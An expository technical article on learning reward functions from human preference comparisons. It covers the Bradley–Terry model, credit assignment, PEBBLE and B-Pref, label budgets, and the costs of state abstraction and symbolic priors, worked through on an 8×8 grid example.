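# State abstraction and priors in learning rewards from human preference comparisons

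## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a task to a computer-controlled agent, such as a simulated robot, by asking someone which of two stretches of its behaviour is better. A program uses the answers to estimate a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the agent can do, and the agent then practises until it scores well by that rule. The approach suits tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. Its main drawback is the human time it takes, because each answer carries little more than one bit of information and a usable reward can take hundreds or thousands of answers.

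Two families of methods try to reduce the number of answers needed. State abstraction treats situations that differ only in unimportant ways as the same, so that one answer applies to many situations. A prior favours some reward functions over others before the first answer arrives. Both methods use an assumption in place of the missing answers, and can fail where that assumption is wrong.

### The comparison loop

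A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. For a robot arm carrying a mug, it might include the angles of the joints, the position and tilt of the mug, and the position of the table. An action is what the agent does next, such as turning each motor slightly. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A reward is a number assigned to a state and an action, with higher numbers being better. The return is the sum of the rewards along a stretch of behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected return over an episode, which is one complete attempt at the task.

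Usually an engineer writes the reward function by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the engineer with a teacher who only compares, and most later work keeps the form they gave the procedure:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores the states and actions.
2. The program cuts two segments, short sequences of states and actions, out of this store and shows them to the teacher, who may be a person or another program.
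3. The teacher marks one segment as better, or the two as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the program discards it. One such answer is a preference comparison, or label.
4. The program refits the reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each state and action, so that preferred segments get higher totals.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward model's numbers, and the changed behaviour supplies new segments for step 2.

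The segments in those experiments were clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. The program trained several reward models at once and chose the pairs on which their predictions differed most. On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Repeating the loop matters more than the choice of pairs. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training, the policy later reached situations the labels didn't cover, where the reward model was wrong. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys.

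### From an answer to a number

Fitting the reward model requires a link between rewards and answers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the model's rewards over segment A, and R(B) for the sum over segment B. The probability that the teacher prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

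The second form shows that the preference probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives segment A a total of 2.0 and segment B a total of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.731. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly this prediction fits the actual answer:

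loss = −(y × ln P(A over B) + (1 − y) × ln P(B over A))

where y is 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. If the teacher chose A, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. Had the teacher chose B, it would have been −ln 0.269 = 1.313. Training adds up the loss over all labels and changes the network's weights to make the sum smaller.

Unlike in this model, people still make mistakes however large the difference between two segments becomes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the teacher responds at random. This lowers the 0.731 above to 0.708. Using a single number for reward is a deeper simplification. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, describes reward modelling as, at best, compressing many dimensions of preference into one scalar, and points out that a person's preferences may shift during a long labelling session while the model treats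 every answer as independent.

### What a few labels leave open

Suppose segment A has four steps. Its total reward of 2.0 could come from 0.5 at each step, from 2.0 when the mug lands on the table and nothing before, or from 5.0 at one step and −1.0 at each of the other three. All three assignments give the same predicted probability, 0.731, and the same loss, 0.313.

The slope of the loss doesn't separate the steps in A either, because raising the reward of any one of them by a small amount lowers the loss by 0.269 times that amount. Only other comparisons, in which some of the same states appear alongside different ones, can separate the steps, and that could take many comparisons. If a task has 10,000 distinct state-action pairs and the program stores a separate reward for each, 100 labels constrain at most 100 independent combinations of those rewards and leave at least 9,900 free. A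 neural network determines the rest by giving similar inputs similar rewards, but which inputs it treats as similar depends on its design and random starting weights as well as on the labels.

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which states in a segment earned the teacher's preference. In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) attribute much of the need for labels to this problem, because many reward functions fit a small set of labels and the choice among them is close to arbitrary. A reward function that credits the wrong states can fit every label and still give the policy the wrong rewards elsewhere.

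If the two segments in each pair have the same length, no number of labels can determine the reward's constant offset either. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the total of each 50-step segment by 50c, so the difference between the totals does not change. The labels therefore do not determine whether an ordinary step is worth +0.1 or −0.1, and the sign of the rewards is a matter of convention.

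This is harmless in episodes of fixed length, because the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return. It can change which policy is best when the agent's behaviour can end an episode early. For example, suppose a walking robot's episode ends when it falls and otherwise lasts 1,000 steps, and the reward model gives +0.1 per step. Staying upright then has a return of 100, and falling at step 20 has a return of 2. If we subtract 0.2 from every reward, the model fits every label equally well, but the returns become −100 for staying upright and −2 for falling at step 20, so reinforcement learning will train the robot to fall as soon as it can. In a maze where reaching the exit ends the episode, positive rewards at every step cause the opposite problem, because the agent can increase its return by staying inside.

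Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero because the labels don't determine what that average should be. They also removed early endings from their test tasks and penalized a fall instead of ending the episode. Their stated reason was that an early ending reveals information about the task, but the change also removes the sign problem. Comparing segments of unequal length would be another solution, since a constant added to each step's reward no longer cancels when one segment has 30 steps and the other 50. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues note in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* that fixed lengths do harm with simulated teachers when the true reward is a constant penalty per step. If every step has a reward of −1, every 50-step segment totals −50, so every comparison is a tie.

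### Abstraction, priors and soft constraints

A state abstraction maps detailed states to a smaller number of abstract states. For example, a postal sorting office that routes letters by postcode ignores house numbers and treats all houses with the same postcode as one destination. A block is a set of detailed states that map to the same abstract state. If the reward model receives only the abstract state, it must give the same action the same reward in every state in a block.

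State abstraction can greatly simplify learning a reward. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen describe 1,048,576 states. If only three of those facts matter to the teacher, the abstraction groups the states into eight blocks of 131,072 each, and a label that gives information about one state also gives information about every other state in its block. The next section formally describes the drawbacks of merging states.

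A prior over rewards is whatever the method assumes about the reward function before it uses any comparisons. Similarly, a house-sitter who has received no instructions still assumes that the owners want their plants kept alive. The prior may be a probability distribution, which gives each candidate reward function a weight. The program multiplies that weight by the probability the candidate assigns to the teacher's answers, so candidates that predict the answers well gain weight relative to the others.

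The prior may also be a penalty added in training:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + λ × penalty

The penalty grows as the reward model departs from some property that the designer expects, and the number λ sets its strength. The penalty is a soft constraint, meaning that it favors reward models with the property but does not rule out others. The learned reward depends almost entirely on the labels when λ is near zero and hardly at all on them when λ is very large. If the penalty equals minus the logarithm of a prior probability and λ is 1, the reward model that minimizes the penalty plus the loss summed over the labels is also the most probable one given the prior and the labels.

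Verma and Metcalf use a penalty of this kind for credit assignment. It is the squared difference between each step's predicted reward and a target. The targets divide the segment's total predicted reward among its steps according to each step's estimated importance, which comes from the attention weights of a second network that predicts the next state.

Attention weights are computed with softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. It raises e to each number and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the list 2, 1, 0 becomes 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The Bradley–Terry formula is softmax applied to two totals. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, an attention layer scores each item in a sequence for its relevance to the current prediction, applies softmax to the scores, and blends information from the items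 in the resulting proportions, which are the attention weights.

### PEBBLE, the common baseline

PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) is the baseline for most of the methods in the following sections. It adds two things to the loop above. The first is a phase before any labeling in which the agent explores without a task, and PEBBLE rewards it for reaching states far from those it has already visited. An untrained agent twitches at random, and a teacher can say little about two clips of twitching, so the exploration phase ensures that the first comparisons show a variety of coherent movements.

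The second addition is that PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step after each update of the reward model. PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly reuses stored experience and so needs fewer steps in the environment. Without the recomputation, SAC would learn from outdated rewards whenever the reward model changed.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, two standard collections of simulated tasks. With 1,400 labels on the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC trained directly on the true reward. A reimplementation of the 2017 method received up to 2,100 labels but did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward. Separately, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by providing 50 labels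 themselves. In the 2017 paper, the researchers had provided 900 labels to teach the same type of robot a backflip. Each result is a single demonstration without a score, so the 18-fold difference is at most a hint of how many fewer labels PEBBLE needs.

### Synthetic teachers

The 1,400 labels came from a synthetic teacher, a program that computes the true reward of both segments from a reward function hidden from the agent and picks the segment with the higher total. Its answers are immediate and free, and because the true reward is known, researchers can measure how well the trained agent actually performs. The teacher also never makes mistakes, which Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered unrealistic. In *B-Pref*, they published a benchmark with six synthetic teachers, one perfect and five that each differ from it in a single respect.

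| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher true total |
| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer when both totals fall below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

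The settings are harsher than they may look. When two segments have true total rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, the Stoc teacher picks the worse one 27% of the time. The Myopic teacher gives the first step of a 50-step segment about 0.6% of the weight it gives the last.

PEBBLE performed well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers. On Quadruped-walk, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, the Equal and Skip teachers even produced better agents than the Oracle, perhaps because forcing a choice between two nearly equal segments trains the reward model on a distinction that hardly exists. Performance often dropped under the Mistake and Stoc teachers, which sometimes give wrong answers, and label smoothing, a standard remedy for faulty labels, did not help. Any claim that a method needs few labels therefore depends on which teacher gave them. A later section considers whether any of the six teachers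 resembles a person.

### How researchers score the result

The usual score on locomotion tasks is the normalised return, which is the true return of the agent trained from preferences divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. If the first agent earns 600 and the second earns 800, the score is 0.75. Scores above 1 occur, since a learned reward can be easier to learn from than the true one.

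In the benchmark paper, Lee and colleagues report the score at the end of training. Metcalf and colleagues compute the ratio at each point during training and average it over the whole run, so their figures can't be compared directly with those in the benchmark paper. Under their measure, an agent that learns slowly scores lower even if it finishes well. Cutting the number of labels from 500 to 50 lowers PEBBLE's average from 0.74 to 0.21 on Walker-walk and from 0.86 to 0.35 on Cheetah-run.

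The usual score for robot-arm tasks is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task, such as opening a door, according to Meta-World's criterion.

Both scores measure behaviour, and only indirectly the reward behind it. To measure reward recovery in the stricter sense, which is how closely the learned reward function matches the true one, some studies use a correlation distance from the EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) family. They evaluate both reward functions on the same collection of steps and remove certain differences that leave the best policy unchanged. They then compute the correlation ρ between the two sets of numbers and convert it into a distance, the square root of (1 − ρ)/2. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for exact opposition.

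Because the distance is based on correlation, it stays the same when a reward function is shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive number. It therefore does not penalise a reward model for missing a constant that equal-length comparisons cannot reveal. But two reward functions at distance 0 may still train opposite behaviour in a task that can end early, as with the walking robot.

### How many labels current methods need

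Label counts have fallen since 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) trains three agents at once and pushes them to behave differently, so that the teacher sees pairs that are easy to tell apart. It allows 100 labels for Cheetah-run and Walker-walk, 250 for Walker-run, 1,000 for Quadruped-walk, and 10 to 20 for steering a point through a simple arena or maze. All the locomotion episodes last 1,000 steps, so the sign problem does not affect these results.

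With few labels, there is little room for error. Driss and colleagues tested their method with a synthetic teacher that answered at random when the two returns differed by less than 10% of the larger one. Their method reached a return of about 750 on Walker-walk, compared with about 350 for PEBBLE. They describe this teacher as the Equal teacher from B-Pref, but the original declares a tie in such cases, which is an easier test than random answers.

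Robot-arm tasks need more labels. Driss and colleagues left out Meta-World because its tasks often need 2,000 to 3,000, which they call unrealistic with people. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used fewer on six of the Meta-World tasks. Its method selects segments with visible motion in different directions and steers exploration toward states like those in the labelled segments. On Door Lock, it reached a success rate near 100% with 250 labels, while the methods it was compared with needed 1,000 or more. Across the six tasks, with budgets of 250 or 1,000 labels, the better of its two versions averaged 97% success at the end of training, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. These figures are means of five runs with a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. In a separate experiment on two tasks, making 10% of the labels wrong sharply reduced the success rate.

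The contractors took three to five seconds per answer. At that pace, working without a break on a single task, a person would need 12 to 21 minutes to give 250 labels and two and a half to just over four hours to give 3,000.

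## What merging states saves and what it discards

Merging states reduces the number of preference labels needed, but it removes every distinction between states in the same block, including any the teacher cares about. Both effects can be calculated exactly on a small task.

### A grid with nine blocks

An agent moves on an 8×8 grid with columns and rows numbered from 0 to 7. At each step it moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stays put, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The teacher wants the agent in the bottom-left corner, cell (0, 0). The true reward of a cell is minus its Manhattan distance to that corner, which is the number of moves needed to get there. Column 3, row 4 has a reward of −7, and the far corner has −14. A later section covers an experiment on a grid of this kind.

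Now suppose the reward model receives only eight true-or-false predicates about a cell: whether it lies on the left, right, top or bottom edge, and whether it is each of the four corners. Cells with the same eight answers form a block, which gives nine blocks: one containing the 36 interior cells, four containing the six non-corner cells of each edge, and four containing a single corner each.

A reward model that stores one number per cell has 64 numbers. Adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, so the labels have to determine 63 reward differences. Merging the cells into nine blocks reduces this to eight.

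### How the error depends on the number of parameters

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a bound for linear rewards. A linear reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner estimates the weights. Storing one number per cell is a special case, with 64 features that each equal 1 in one cell and 0 elsewhere. If the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model and the learner minimises the cross-entropy loss over n labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ

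error ≤ C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The error here is the root-mean-square gap between the estimated and true reward differences over the pairs the teacher compared. The squared error is proportional to the number of parameters and inversely proportional to the number of labels. Without further assumptions about the reward, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

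For 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is 3.0. Replacing d with the number of free differences lowers the sum in the bound from 66 to 11, so the merged reward needs about a sixth as many labels for the same guarantee.

A simpler count gives a similar answer. Each comparison the teacher makes links two cells. If no link joins two groups of cells, all the rewards in one group can shift by the same amount without changing the prediction for any of these comparisons. Linking all 64 cells takes at least 63 comparisons, while linking nine blocks takes at least eight.

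The constant C makes the bound useless for predicting how many labels are needed. A Bradley–Terry teacher who compares two options five reward units apart picks the better one 99.3% of the time, so another answer reveals little about whether the gap is five or six. When differences can reach five, this multiplies the error in the bound of Zhu and colleagues by about 150, and the required number of labels by the square of that, about 22,600. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) proved a tighter bound that multiplies the number of labels by only 150. But rewards on the grid differ by up to 14, which raises even the tighter factor to 1.2 million. The bound is therefore informative only for comparing 63 with 8, and a neural network, which learns its own features, has no such simple count.

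A small error on the compared pairs also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which the policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many labels it has. This happens because the data hardly cover some actions, so an overestimate of their reward goes uncorrected and leads the policy to choose them. Zhu and colleagues address this by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each estimate. Merging states also helps with coverage, but only if a block's reward fits the cells in it that the teacher has never seen.

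### Fewer parameters without merging

The true reward on the grid is −column − row. A linear model with the column and row numbers as features represents this reward exactly with two weights, while the nine blocks use more parameters and still lose detail. The difficulty with the linear model is knowing which features to use.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) showed in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that if only k of the d candidate features matter and the learner isn't told which, the best achievable squared error after n comparisons is proportional to k × ln(d/k) / n instead of d/n. For a reward that is a weighted sum of three out of twenty facts about a kitchen, k × ln(d/k) is 5.7, compared with 20 for d.

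Reaching this rate requires searching every possible set of k features, and there are 75 million ways to choose 5 from 100. Yao and colleagues therefore analysed a soft constraint, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets most weights to zero. This method comes close to the best rate when the features don't overlap too much.

The practical gains were smaller. Yao and colleagues fitted reward models to human comparisons of chatbot answers, using 2,048 features from a small language model. The penalty raised the share of correct predictions by at least 3%. The fitted model used about 4.5% of the features when trained on 800 labels and 7.5% when trained on 3,200. When they trained the whole network instead of only its last layer, the gain was 0.9%.

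### What the nine blocks lose

The interior block contains cells at distances from 2 to 12, and the reward model must give them all the same reward. A block's reward is usually defined as a weighted average of its states' rewards, as in *Learning Dynamic Abstract Representations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Dadvar, Nayyar and Srivastava, 2022). With equal weights, the interior gets −7, the two edges that touch the goal get −3.5, and the two far edges get −10.5.

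Over all 64 cells, the variance of the true reward is 10.5. The variance within the interior block is 5.83, and within each edge it is 2.92. Weighted by the number of cells, this gives

(36 × 5.83 + 24 × 2.92) / 64 = 4.375

So about 42% of the reward's variation lies inside the blocks, where the merged reward can't represent it.

More labels don't help. Suppose segment A passes through interior cells at distances 5, 4, 3 and 2, and segment B through interior cells at distances 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their true totals are −14 and −42, so a teacher who makes no mistakes always picks A. The merged model gives both segments a total of −28 and predicts a probability of 0.5. Raising the interior reward raises both totals equally, so the slope of the loss is zero and no number of such labels changes the model. The merged model also ties 34% of all pairs of single cells at different distances from the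 goal, because both cells lie within one block.

Labels comparing cells in different blocks do change the model, but they can contradict each other. Most cells on the left edge are closer to the goal than most interior cells, yet the interior cell (1, 1) is closer than the edge cell (0, 6). The merged model therefore cannot distinguish a perfect teacher from one who sometimes makes mistakes.

Merging states does not worsen the agent's behaviour in this example. If the policy still receives the exact cell and has time to reach the corner, the merged reward makes the agent move to a near edge and then along that edge to the goal. This is a shortest path, and every shortest path has the same true return.

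If the goal moves to (3, 3) and the nine blocks stay the same, merging loses a similar share of the variation, 46%, but the merged reward is now the same in every interior cell. Once the agent enters the interior, it has no reason to go further, so it may stop at (6, 6), six moves from the goal. The share of variation lost therefore doesn't predict the harm to behaviour, which a later section examines for features that the teacher cares about.

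### When the saving runs out

More labels reduce the estimation error but not the loss from merging. Under the merged reward, the squared error in the reward difference between two randomly picked cells is at least 2 × 4.375 = 8.75. Suppose, for illustration, that estimation adds 16 × d / n, where d is the number of free differences.

| Labels | Squared error, one reward per cell | Squared error, nine blocks |
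|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20.2 | 11.3 |
| 100 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

Under this assumption, merging helps up to about 100 labels and hurts beyond that. With 50 labels, the detailed model is barely better than one that gives every cell the same reward (squared error 21). A different constant would change the number of labels at which merging starts to hurt, but there is always such a number if the true reward varies within blocks.

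The best level of abstraction therefore depends on the amount of data. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a statistical test to choose among candidate abstractions and prove a guarantee that holds with limited data. Their agent learns a model of its environment rather than a teacher's preferences, but it also has to choose between a coarse description that it can estimate well and a fine one that it can't.

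### Five classes of abstraction

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the rules for merging states into five classes. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The classes use discounted returns, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, with γ a little below 1. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of blocks each class allows on the grid when the goal is in the corner.

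| Class | What states in a block have in common | What merging discards | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | The reward of every action and its chance of leading to each block | Which state of the block the agent is in | 64 |
| Qπ-irrelevance | The return of every action under any policy | How that return divides into immediate and later rewards | 64 |
| Q*-irrelevance | The best return obtainable after every action | Returns under worse policies | 39 |
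| a*-irrelevance | A best action and its return | How much worse the other actions are | 22 |
| π*-irrelevance | A best action | How good the states are | 2 |

Only model-irrelevance guarantees that all states in a block have the same reward, and on the grid it allows no merging. Cells at different distances can't be merged because they have different rewards. Cells at the same distance but in different columns can't be merged either, because an agent that keeps moving left hits the wall sooner from one than from the other.

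Q*-irrelevance merges interior cells at equal distances, since they are equivalent under the best policy. π*-irrelevance needs only two blocks: the leftmost column, where the best move is down, and all other cells, where it is left.

The nine blocks belong only to this last class, because moving left is a best action in every interior cell. If the goal is at (3, 3), they belong to none of the classes, because cells on opposite sides of the goal need opposite moves.

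Under π*-irrelevance, some policy based only on the blocks is optimal, but a learning algorithm may not find it. In the interior, a move to the left reaches the left edge only from column 1. A program given only the blocks averages this to a one-in-six chance, although the true chance depends on where the agent came from. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the merged process is only partially observable, and that treating it as an ordinary MDP can lead to poor performance.

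### Merging states that are nearly alike

Real states are rarely identical, so exact classes merge little. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved guarantees for four kinds of abstraction that merge states when they are similar enough. If the best returns after each action differ by at most ε within a block, the policy learned on the blocks loses at most

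2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy. This is a weak guarantee when the agent plans far ahead. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100, yet an ε of 0.1 gives a bound of 2,000. The bound drops below 100 only when ε is less than 0.005.

A simpler bound applies when only the reward uses merged states and the policy still receives the detailed state. If the merged reward is wrong by at most e at any step, its estimate of any policy's return over H steps is wrong by at most e × H. The policy with the highest estimated return therefore has a true return at most 2 × e × H below that of the best policy.

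With the goal in the corner of the grid, e is 5 and the bound on the loss over 20 steps is 200, but the actual loss is zero. With the goal at (3, 3), e is 3 and the bound is 120, and an agent that starts at (6, 6) and stays there loses 99. The bound is looser for the harmless merge than for the harmful one because it depends on the size of the error but not its position.

A policy that depends only on blocks may be unable to represent good behaviour, whatever algorithm is used to learn it. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by combining the blocks with options, which are ready-made stretches of behaviour that the agent can select as if they were single actions. It identifies combinations that can still represent a nearly optimal policy.

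### Abstraction as compression

Rate-distortion theory studies the fewest bits needed to describe something within a given amount of error. MP3 applies this idea by dropping sounds that listeners would barely hear. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues, in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, used the theory to study agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations. The abstraction is the compressed description, and the error is the performance lost by acting on it. Their algorithm looks for an abstraction that balances compression against lost performance.

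Identifying one of the 64 cells takes 6 bits. The reward depends only on the cell's exact distance from the corner, which takes 3.7 bits on average to specify. Specifying a best move takes only 0.54 bits. Identifying one of the nine blocks takes 2.1 bits, which is more than is needed to specify a best move but too little to preserve the reward.

Those 2.1 bits are also used inefficiently. Dividing the cells into five bands instead, by distances 0–2, 3–5, 6–8, 9–11 and 12–14, takes 2.2 bits and leaves only four free differences, but it loses 6% of the reward's variation instead of 42%.

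### The abstraction depends on the reward

Drawing those five bands requires knowing that the teacher cares about the distance to one particular corner, which is most of what the labels were supposed to reveal. The same problem arises in ordinary reinforcement learning. David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), points out that exact abstractions often require solving for optimal behaviour first, which defeats their purpose.

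Arumugam and Van Roy (2020), in *Randomized Value Functions via Posterior State-Abstraction Sampling*, call this a "chicken-or-egg" problem and try to learn the abstraction and the values together. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over possible abstractions and another over the values of the blocks, and updates both from experience. They tested it on simulated one-step decisions with 10 or 30 states and five true blocks. It did better than an agent that used no abstraction and worse than one that was given the true blocks in advance. It gained most when several tasks shared the same blocks. These agents observed rewards as numbers, so a learner that gets about one bit per answer would have much less evidence for finding the blocks.

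Another option is to reuse an abstraction from earlier tasks. Jong and Stone argue that discovering structure is harder than learning a policy, so they propose discovering it in easy tasks and reusing it in hard ones. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* measures the benefit by comparing the time needed to solve a new task with and without the transferred information. But reuse assumes that the new reward depends on the same distinctions between states as the old ones, and moving the goal on the grid from the corner to (3, 3) breaks that assumption.

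An agent can also group states by how the environment responds to its actions, which requires no labels. The nine blocks, for example, group cells by which moves a wall prevents. The agent could find these blocks by bumping into walls, but they help it learn the reward only if the teacher's preferences happen to match this grouping.

### What comparisons could never reveal

Some gaps in a learned reward have causes other than merging states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. They call a reward partially identifiable when several candidates fit the data equally well, and they identify those candidates for several kinds of data, including trajectory comparisons. They also examine whether the differences between the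 candidates matter for a given use, such as training a policy.

The constant offset is one such difference. Others depend on which segments the teacher sees. Suppose every segment runs from the far corner of the grid, 14 moves away, to the goal. Adding 1 to the reward for each step that brings the agent closer and subtracting 1 for each step that takes it further away would raise every total by 14, so no answer would change. The answers could change if some segments started or ended at different distances from the goal.

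The scale of the reward also can't be recovered from a teacher who never makes mistakes, because doubling every reward leaves all of that teacher's choices the same. If the reward penalizes distance and each segment is a single cell, squaring the distances doesn't change the choices either, because the teacher still prefers the closer cell. Longer segments can separate these two rewards. For example, the teacher prefers two steps at distance 5 to one step at distance 1 and one at distance 8 when distances are squared (a total of 50 against 65), but has the opposite preference when they are not (10 against 9).

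A reward with one number per cell has 64 degrees of freedom on the grid. One is a constant offset, which cannot be learned from comparisons even without merging. Eight are differences between blocks, which the merged model can still learn. Merging discards only the other 55, which are differences within blocks. A reward model that could represent them would learn them from a Bradley–Terry teacher's answers, given enough labels.

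### Four places where an abstraction can enter

All these losses occur only when the reward model receives the block instead of the detailed state. The model then gives any two interior cells the same reward, whatever its parameters, so the loss lasts as long as the blocks stay fixed.

The blocks can change during training. Dadvar and colleagues start with a few large blocks and split one when the estimated returns of its states vary too much. A preference learner could similarly use its labels to split the interior block when the teacher keeps choosing the nearer cell where the model predicts a tie. Learned encoders, covered in a later section, also adjust the map during training.

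An abstraction can instead act as a soft constraint. The reward model then receives the exact cell, and a penalty discourages different rewards within a block. Take two interior cells, and let the penalty be 10 times the square of the difference between their rewards. If the teacher prefers the nearer cell every time, minimising the penalty plus the summed loss gives these predictions:

| Labels | Predicted probability that the nearer cell wins |
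|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

If the block were the model's input, every entry in the last column would be 0.50. A strong penalty increases the number of labels needed if the abstraction is wrong, but enough labels can still overcome it. Yao and colleagues derive a strength for their own penalty that shrinks as 1/√n relative to the average loss per label, so the assumption has less influence as labels accumulate.

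Canonaco and colleagues use abstraction as a similar hint when the reward is known. They solve the merged task first, then give the agent extra reward for moving to states whose blocks have a higher value. Without a time limit, the extra reward doesn't change the best policy, even if the blocks are badly chosen. A time limit can introduce a bias, because the extra reward then depends on where the episode ends.

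The abstraction may also describe the teacher. A program could assume that people who watch short clips notice whether the agent touches a wall but not which interior cell it is in. It would treat a choice between two interior segments as a guess, while still storing a separate reward for each cell. Suppose the program assigns this assumption a probability of 95%, and assigns the remaining 5% to the possibility that the teacher picks the nearer cell 90% of the time. If the teacher picks the nearer cell five times in a row, the two explanations become about equally likely. After ten such choices in a row, the probability of the original assumption falls to 5%.

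If the program treats the assumption as certain, no answer can overturn it, and the rewards inside each block stay as the prior set them. The model can still represent differences between rewards within a block, so it could learn them from a demonstration or a different teacher.

Finally, a program might use the abstraction just to choose which questions to ask the teacher. The grid has 2,016 pairs of cells but only 36 pairs of blocks, so choosing among pairs of blocks avoids asking nearly the same question twice. Similarly, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' program collects a batch of segment pairs and selects those whose feature differences should reveal the most about the reward. Every answer still trains the full reward model, so a poor choice of questions slows learning but doesn't rule out any reward function.

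Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair of options whose feature difference earlier questions have covered least. If the features are the nine blocks, two interior cells have a feature difference of zero, so this rule never selects the pair that would show the blocks to be wrong. Drawing some questions at random from all pairs of cells avoids this problem, since about a third of those random pairs on the grid would fall inside a single block.

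## Priors computed over symbols

A program can use an abstraction to judge which steps of a segment mattered, while the reward model keeps its detailed input. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) applies this idea in a method called PRIOR (PRIor Over Rewards). The method describes each state by a few true-or-false predicates, computes two priors from these descriptions, and adds both as soft constraints when it trains the reward model. It computes the priors in hindsight, after the segment has ended. Verma and Metcalf presented the method at a NeurIPS workshop and described the results as "initial experiments" in their abstract.

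### From observations to predicates

The symbolic state is the set of predicates that are true of a state. On the 8×8 grid from the previous section, cell (0, 5) becomes the set {left edge}, and cell (3, 4) becomes the empty set because it touches no edge. Eight predicates could form 256 sets, but only nine occur on the grid, one for each of the nine blocks described earlier.

A short program can compute these predicates from the cell's coordinates, but if the observation is an image, something has to recognise them in it. PRIOR takes its general method from *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), which aims to explain an agent's plans in terms its user already knows. *Bridging the Gap* trains one classifier for each concept, using examples of states where the concept holds and states where it doesn't.

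The experiments on the Atari platform game Montezuma's Revenge used ten concepts per screen, such as whether a skull is to the agent's left. The classifiers for these concepts were right 99.72% of the time on average. But an eight-step segment requires 80 classifications, so if the errors are independent, about 20% of segments contain at least one wrong symbol.

Sreedharan and colleagues asked graduate students to play two versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and describe the concepts that seemed relevant. Six students named 25 concepts for one version, and seven named 38 for the other. The researchers kept 18 and 32 of these, respectively, based on how often each appeared in game states. This criterion is risky for learning a reward, because a teacher may care most about something that rarely happens, such as a breakage.

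Someone must also supply the examples for each classifier. Sreedharan and colleagues wrote scripts to collect them, which is easy in a game but hard in a kitchen. Comparing label counts leaves out this work.

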